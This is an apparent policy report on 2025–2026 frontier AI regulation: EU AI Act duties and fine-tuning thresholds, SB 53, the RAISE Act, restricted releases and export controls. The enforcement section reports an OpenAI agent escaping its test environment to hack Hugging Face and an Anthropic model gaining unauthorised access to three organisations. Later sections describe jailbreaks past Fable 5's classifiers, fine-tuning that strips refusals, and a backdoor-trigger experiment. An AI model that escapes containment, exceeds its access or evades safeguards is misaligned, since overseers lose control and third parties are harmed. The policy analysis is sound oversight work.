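The clinic that fine-tuned a base model to sort patients' messages had no way to learn where the pretraining text came from. The Act requires the base model's developer to provide that information without being asked. But this requirement doesn't apply if the model qualifies as open-source, and a clinic with confidential records has good reason to choose an open-source model because it can run the model on its own machines.

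To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free. A research-only licence like the first LLaMA's does not qualify, nor does a licence like Llama 2's, which restricts use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission allows narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate to the risk. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as charging for the model unless it is strictly for security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

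The Act justifies the exemption by assuming that a developer who publishes all this has already been very open. According to the Commission's guidelines, an open licence may still reveal little about training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. An open licence could also reveal little about safety tests. People who download the weights can run their own tests, but the weights don't show what the developer tested or found.

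The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious damage across the EU. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights from theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold applies to all training combined. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so later training equal to about 3% of the threshold would put the model over it.

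The public summary covers training data, the subject on which companies scored worst in the Transparency Index. The Commission's compulsory template, as described in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, asks for a list of the main data collections. Providers must also explain how they processed the data, respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal material, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. The Commission will not audit the contents item by item. Such a summary would not have revealed the duplicate books in BookCorpus, for example, but it would have named the dataset, so an auditor would have known to check it.

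### The Code of Practice and its form

The Act describes these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details them in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use the Code to show they comply. Others have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which combines the first two kinds of document and marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. It covers the model's size and design, its licence, its intended uses, the origin and selection of its data, and the computation and energy used in training. Regulators receive more of this than downstream developers do. A provider that has modified an earlier general-purpose model is expected to name it on the form, whereas naming the parent model is optional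 on Hugging Face. The Code encourages companies to publish the completed form but doesn't require it, so most of the information may never reach the public.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework for managing severe risks and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They must also state in the framework who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. Signatories must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. A clear division of roles might have helped at Google in 2023, when employees disagreed about whether Bard's reviewers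 could recommend blocking its release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the EU AI Act. The European Commission has reported that most providers of the most advanced models signed.

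### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

A downstream developer who changes a model could, in principle, become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this should happen only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Their practical test is whether the change used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

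For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and a company fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The company would have to do about 110,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. A developer that fine-tunes all of a model's parameters reaches it by using a third as many tokens as the original developer did, because the parameter count cancels out of the comparison. Training adapters takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a developer could use half as many tokens as the original developer before it became a provider.

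If the downstream developer doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. A developer who exceeds the limit must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the developer also takes on the full set of safety duties.

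Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, shows how high the threshold is. The first version, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing that pretraining on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model. The rule doesn't apply here because the same team made both versions, but the table shows how it would apply to an outsider who had done the same work.

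| Modification | Operations | One-third line | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.0075% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion, 4 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 80% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 40% |

These figures exclude post-training, which would add to both Apertus totals. Even so, a project could train a model to understand images and sound, and quadruple the length of text it can handle, without clearly becoming the provider of a new model.

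The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today and calls the test forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold so that the rule wouldn't discourage people from modifying small models. Computation is also easy to estimate, which helps companies that want to know their duties before they start.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to changes in its safety. The experiments by Qi, Betley and their colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that some institutions have quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's abilities with fairly small datasets. The guidelines allow for such cases, because the one-third test is only "indicative" and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly.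 The Commission's FAQ is more reassuring to developers because it treats the one-third test as decisive. Neither document is binding, so a court would have to settle the point.

Under the guidelines, a developer outside the EU can clearly exclude the EU from the places where people may use its model. If a company then builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the company counts as the model's provider and would owe the AI Office documentation about training it had no part in.

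### What the Apertus team published

Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026 with far more documentation than most developers provide. They published the weights, intermediate versions from each main stage of training, and the code for data preparation, training and testing. A public list gives the name, version and licence of every training dataset. They also released the examples and preference comparisons used in post-training, and a charter of principles meant to guide the models' behaviour. The report covers energy consumption, known limitations and manual tests for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. For the first Apertus, the team had also published transparency documents that followed the EU's template.

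With these materials, an outsider can check whether a test question was in the training data or study which stage of training introduced a fault. Developers who publish weights usually can't contact the people who use them. Xu and colleagues addressed this by requiring people to accept a usage policy before downloading the final models from Hugging Face. The team can then contact them about updates, but it has no contact with people who get a copy elsewhere.

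The larger Apertus model used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in pretraining, by the six-operations formula. This is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the team may have been free to skip the technical documentation. Apertus shows what a developer can publish when secrecy has no commercial value, but it is weaker evidence of what the law can make a company disclose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, so a downstream developer may have to choose between better documentation and better performance.

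### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. A recall would not reach weights that people had already downloaded. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

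EU lawmakers had amended the Act shortly before. The Council, which represents the member states, formally adopted the amendments, a package known as the AI Omnibus, that summer, as WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported. The package kept the start date for enforcement on general-purpose models but postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

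The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the weights, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of these companies hadn't published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions.

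The summaries had been due for a year for new models, while models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. In January 2026 Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers as slow to comply, and by August many had still supplied thin summaries or none. The duty achieved little in its first year because it was not enforced. Formal requests are harder to ignore, because a company can be fined just for repeatedly refusing to answer. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests are only a step before a possible investigation.

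In October the dispute moved from missing documentation to dangerous behaviour by models. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

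Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development as well as use. The outcome may depend on whether the model was already on the market in some form. If the lawyers are right, a company would have to give the EU a risk assessment for a finished product but could escape scrutiny for an accident during its development.

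Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has since appointed a scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers, so a downstream developer can now report never having received the required information.

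### California's SB 53

California's law grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about their data, safety practices and tests, while the state would protect whistleblowers and outside testers and collect reports of harm after release. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

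California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning by the same developer. The strictest requirements apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates' revenue.

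Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days.

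The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks, and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The White House commitments set no such deadline, so Google could publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card weeks after releasing the model without clearly breaking them.

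Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a leak like LLaMA's would not normally qualify. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation.

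Bommasani and colleagues treated outside verification as an important part of transparency. SB 53 requires companies to disclose whether outsiders tested a model but doesn't require them to allow such testing. Instead, it requires each company to follow its own published framework.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking that provision at least three times. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework says that the company will assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and these tiers determine the safeguards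 the model needs.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four dangers, although GPT-6 Astra's card was long and had room for the tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework shows how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk under the older framework, so it does not appear to have been trying to hide that danger.

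The reply is less convincing on loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include that category, so the older ratings can't replace the missing one. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, but customers can't know. Loss of control was also the danger in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. The watchdog's analysis isn't a legal finding, and a court might read the framework more generously. Still, anyone can compare the promises with the system cards, and before SB 53 a gap between the two would have carried no legal risk.

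The penalty is small for a company this large. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, whereas the EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. A public accusation may harm the company more than the fine would.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports.

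| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶, from companies with over $500 million in revenue | The same as SB 53 |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
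| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to report under it. Its main practical addition is a shorter reporting deadline. A company that has to file in New York within three days will have little reason to take the 15 days California allows.

### Small developers, company-written rules and derivatives

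The thresholds in these laws address much of the concern, often raised by critics, that paperwork will hurt small developers most. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and almost nobody who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider in the EU. The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ operations, does cover some small organisations that pretrain their own models. At the price Stanford paid for computing in early 2023, that many operations would have cost roughly $800,000. The price has fallen since, so each year the threshold covers developers with smaller budgets. The Commission can raise it, and the open-source exemption already spares many of these developers the longest documents.

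A stronger objection is that companies write the rules they are judged by. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that promises detailed ratings can break the law by omitting them, while a competitor that promised less can omit them legally. Over time, lawyers may advise companies to make their frameworks vague. Legislators had some reason to start this way, since in 2025 there were no agreed tests to write into law and a fixed list would soon have gone out of date. But that is a better reason to let companies choose their methods than to let them choose what to disclose. The law could require companies to disclose a minimum set of results for every model and let them add more.

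The EU's Code comes closer to this, because its signatories don't decide which duties it contains. But the regulator still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that several European organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November asking for the means to verify claims about computation and test results. Without a way to check, a false figure could keep a model below the threshold where most scrutiny begins.

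Derivative models remain the largest gap in these laws. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a few thousand examples and uploads the result falls far below the EU's one-third threshold and has no duties under SB 53. Rules on high-risk products will cover some of what people build with such models, but the Omnibus delayed them until the end of 2027. Applying a provider's full duties to every fine-tuned model would be excessive, since most are experiments that few people download. The law could instead require one line on the model card that names the parent model and states whether anyone has repeated its safety tests.

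## Restricted release and government review in 2026

The disclosure laws let developers decide whether to release their models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI again withheld their strongest models from the public at first. The US government also began to influence who could use these models, although no law had been written for that purpose.

### Vetted customers first

Anthropic staged the release of its Mythos models by customer, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-2 in order of model size. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and fix software flaws before criminals had a comparable tool. *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in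 usage credits and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Much of Fable's protection comes from classifiers that check a conversation as it happens and block anything that looks like a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them should reach only a harmless task. As a result, the classifiers sometimes interrupt honest programmers' routine work.

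Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, through which organisations can apply for abilities that Fable 5.2 blocks. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. The public seems to lose little outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%.

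These programmes are a form of structured access, and Anthropic chooses which defenders get a head start. A small company outside them benefits only when a partner fixes software the company uses.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government can therefore get access before even these vetted customers, whom it helps to choose. News reports often misdescribe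 the period as 30 days before public release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to require Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

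The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

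Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. But if the tests were sound, the reported technique added almost no risk, and the order kept Fable 5 from its users for 19 days to suppress an ability that people could get elsewhere. The tests don't show that Fable 5 was harmless in general. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a more complete failure of its safeguards would have mattered much more.

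In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

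Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute, but argued that this order had lacked clear rules and technical grounds. The company has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools (a measure of marginal risk), how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Such a scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to debate in June.

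### OpenAI's limited preview

The government intervened at an earlier stage with GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group before any wider release. The article called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. The preview began on 26 June.

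Accounts differ on who chose the group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. A White House official denied giving approvals for AI releases, but CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding who got early access to new models, a choice developers had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

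OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. The preview covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. Holding back Terra can't have prevented much harm unless Terra was considerably better at hacking than at most other things. But the restriction was short, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July.

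Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI's voluntary limit with the order that had left Anthropic no choice. The difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that executives considered it risky to skip a government review, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

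This is the main support for Conner's description of the system, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), as licensing without a licensing law. Under a licensing law, a company could read the standard, receive a decision and challenge it in court, none of which it can do when it agrees to an informal request. But the description fits developers who publish their models' weights much less well, because the government has asked little of them.

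### The August framework and its exemption

On 4 August, officials presented AI companies with the voluntary framework promised in the June order. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the most detail. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access, stores the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which should reduce the differences between the version tested and the version released.

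The framework left out open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in both Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Ramkumar specified that the exemption was for open models made by American companies. Chinese developers were never likely to take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

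One motive for the exemption was probably commercial. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said on the day of the meeting that he wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* also interpreted the exemption as a sign that the administration wanted more American open models after the attention Chinese ones had received. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, so the exemption may have had little immediate effect.

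As a safety rule, though, it is backwards, because nobody can withdraw published weights after a bad test result.

Officials seem to have recognised the problem quickly. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that at the same meeting they told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing Wired, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models that matched the best closed ones.

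Whether it has done so is still unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In October Conner wrote that there was still no public answer about which models it covers, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The exemption is therefore the last policy that several news organisations confirmed, and the change is a reported plan.

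Critics on the left and right object to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public-records request for the document. Start-ups can't prepare for a review without knowing its threshold, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only large companies have read the rules and that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview.

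### Bans, tests and "regulatory capture"

Developers' stated positions on open-weight models are closer together than in the debate as it is often framed, where closed developers want a ban and open developers want no rules. In July both Anthropic and Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wanted export controls on powerful AI chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, whether open or closed.

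Each company's position also suits its business, because distillation helps Anthropic's competitors and free models encourage people to buy Nvidia's processors. Business users also have a reason to oppose restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

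People disagree more sharply about compulsory testing. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

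Sacks's charge deserves an answer, because a rich company can afford tests that might ruin a small one, and a company that helps write the tests can favour its own methods. The danger depends on the law's threshold. A law covering only the few most capable models would bind Anthropic and exempt nearly everyone else, as California's revenue limit does. The charge also applies to the administration's own framework, which large companies could read before their smaller competitors. A published law would at least let those competitors see the terms and oppose them.

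### Export controls after publication

An export control depends on someone being able to refuse to send a controlled item to a foreign recipient. Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because the models ran on servers it controlled. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withhold them from foreign recipients. American export rules also generally exclude software and technology already freely available to the public. For Chinese models, the Commerce Department has no American exporter to restrict.

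Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". Amodei stresses one such chokepoint, the supply of advanced chips. Controls on chips can slow the training of future models and make very large ones expensive to run, but they don't affect small models that people have already downloaded.

The US government has also considered acting against the developers. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and another senior official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distillation from Anthropic's models. Such measures could hurt a developer's revenue and deter the next release. But only law-abiding businesses would stop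 using the existing weights, losing a cheap tool, while criminal groups would keep their copies.

### Small models for outside researchers

Restricted access also shuts out most safety researchers. As a compromise, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that any developer releasing a leading closed model must also publish the weights of a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, use the same training data and learn from the large model by distillation. The developer would release it one to three months after the large model, with a model card, a general description of the data and the training scripts. Upadhyay and colleagues work at Martian, a company that studies how models work internally.

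The proposal assumes that safety methods found on a small model also work on a large one. In one experiment it cites, researchers started with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They found a change to its internal calculations that almost always stopped the trigger from working. They then translated this change for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest, and an analog would have to stand in for a model 20 to 200 times its size.

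Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, of which $70,053 pays for 5,700 processor-hours of initial training. This looks far too low if the analog must really use the same data. Training 8 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, would take

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A modern processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1.1 million hours, nearly 200 times the estimate. At the same hourly price, those hours would cost around $13.5 million. A leading developer could afford that, but the rule would no longer cost almost nothing.

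Releasing an analog of Mythos also poses a security problem, because it might be an unusually good hacking tool for its size. DeepSeek's small distilled models showed that a student model can pick up real skill from a stronger teacher. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security test before each release. Researchers could use an analog that passed to study bias, hidden behaviour or the effects of training data, but not to judge how dangerous the full model was, because the analog would lack the dangerous abilities.

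### What a few months are worth

Open-weight models have been reaching the hacking ability of closed ones in roughly 4 to 7 months, so restricting a closed model mostly buys time for repairs. Suppose defenders with early access find a set of flaws at once, and owners fix half of those that remain every h months. When a comparable open-weight model arrives after L months, the share still unfixed is

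(1/2)^(L/h)

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Unfixed after 4 months | Unfixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The repair times are invented, and real defenders don't find every flaw on the first day. But the table shows why the same restriction could be very useful for a web browser that updates itself and nearly useless for hospital equipment that its owner seldom updates. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the bottleneck now that models can find so many. In the middle row, halving the repair time to six weeks would cut the share of flaws left after four months from 40% to 16%, while adding three months to the delay would cut it only to 20%.

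Restricting one company's model achieves less if a competitor already sells something similar, which was Anthropic's complaint in June. The lead can also end early if somebody steals the weights. A review that covers only American closed models can't lengthen the lead, which ends when somebody publishes comparable weights. Testing American open-weight models before release would help if one of them was about to be the first to match the restricted model. If a Chinese model is likely to be first, the United States would need China's cooperation to gain more time. China's October proposal to control exports of AI hacking tools suggests that the two governments may have some common ground.
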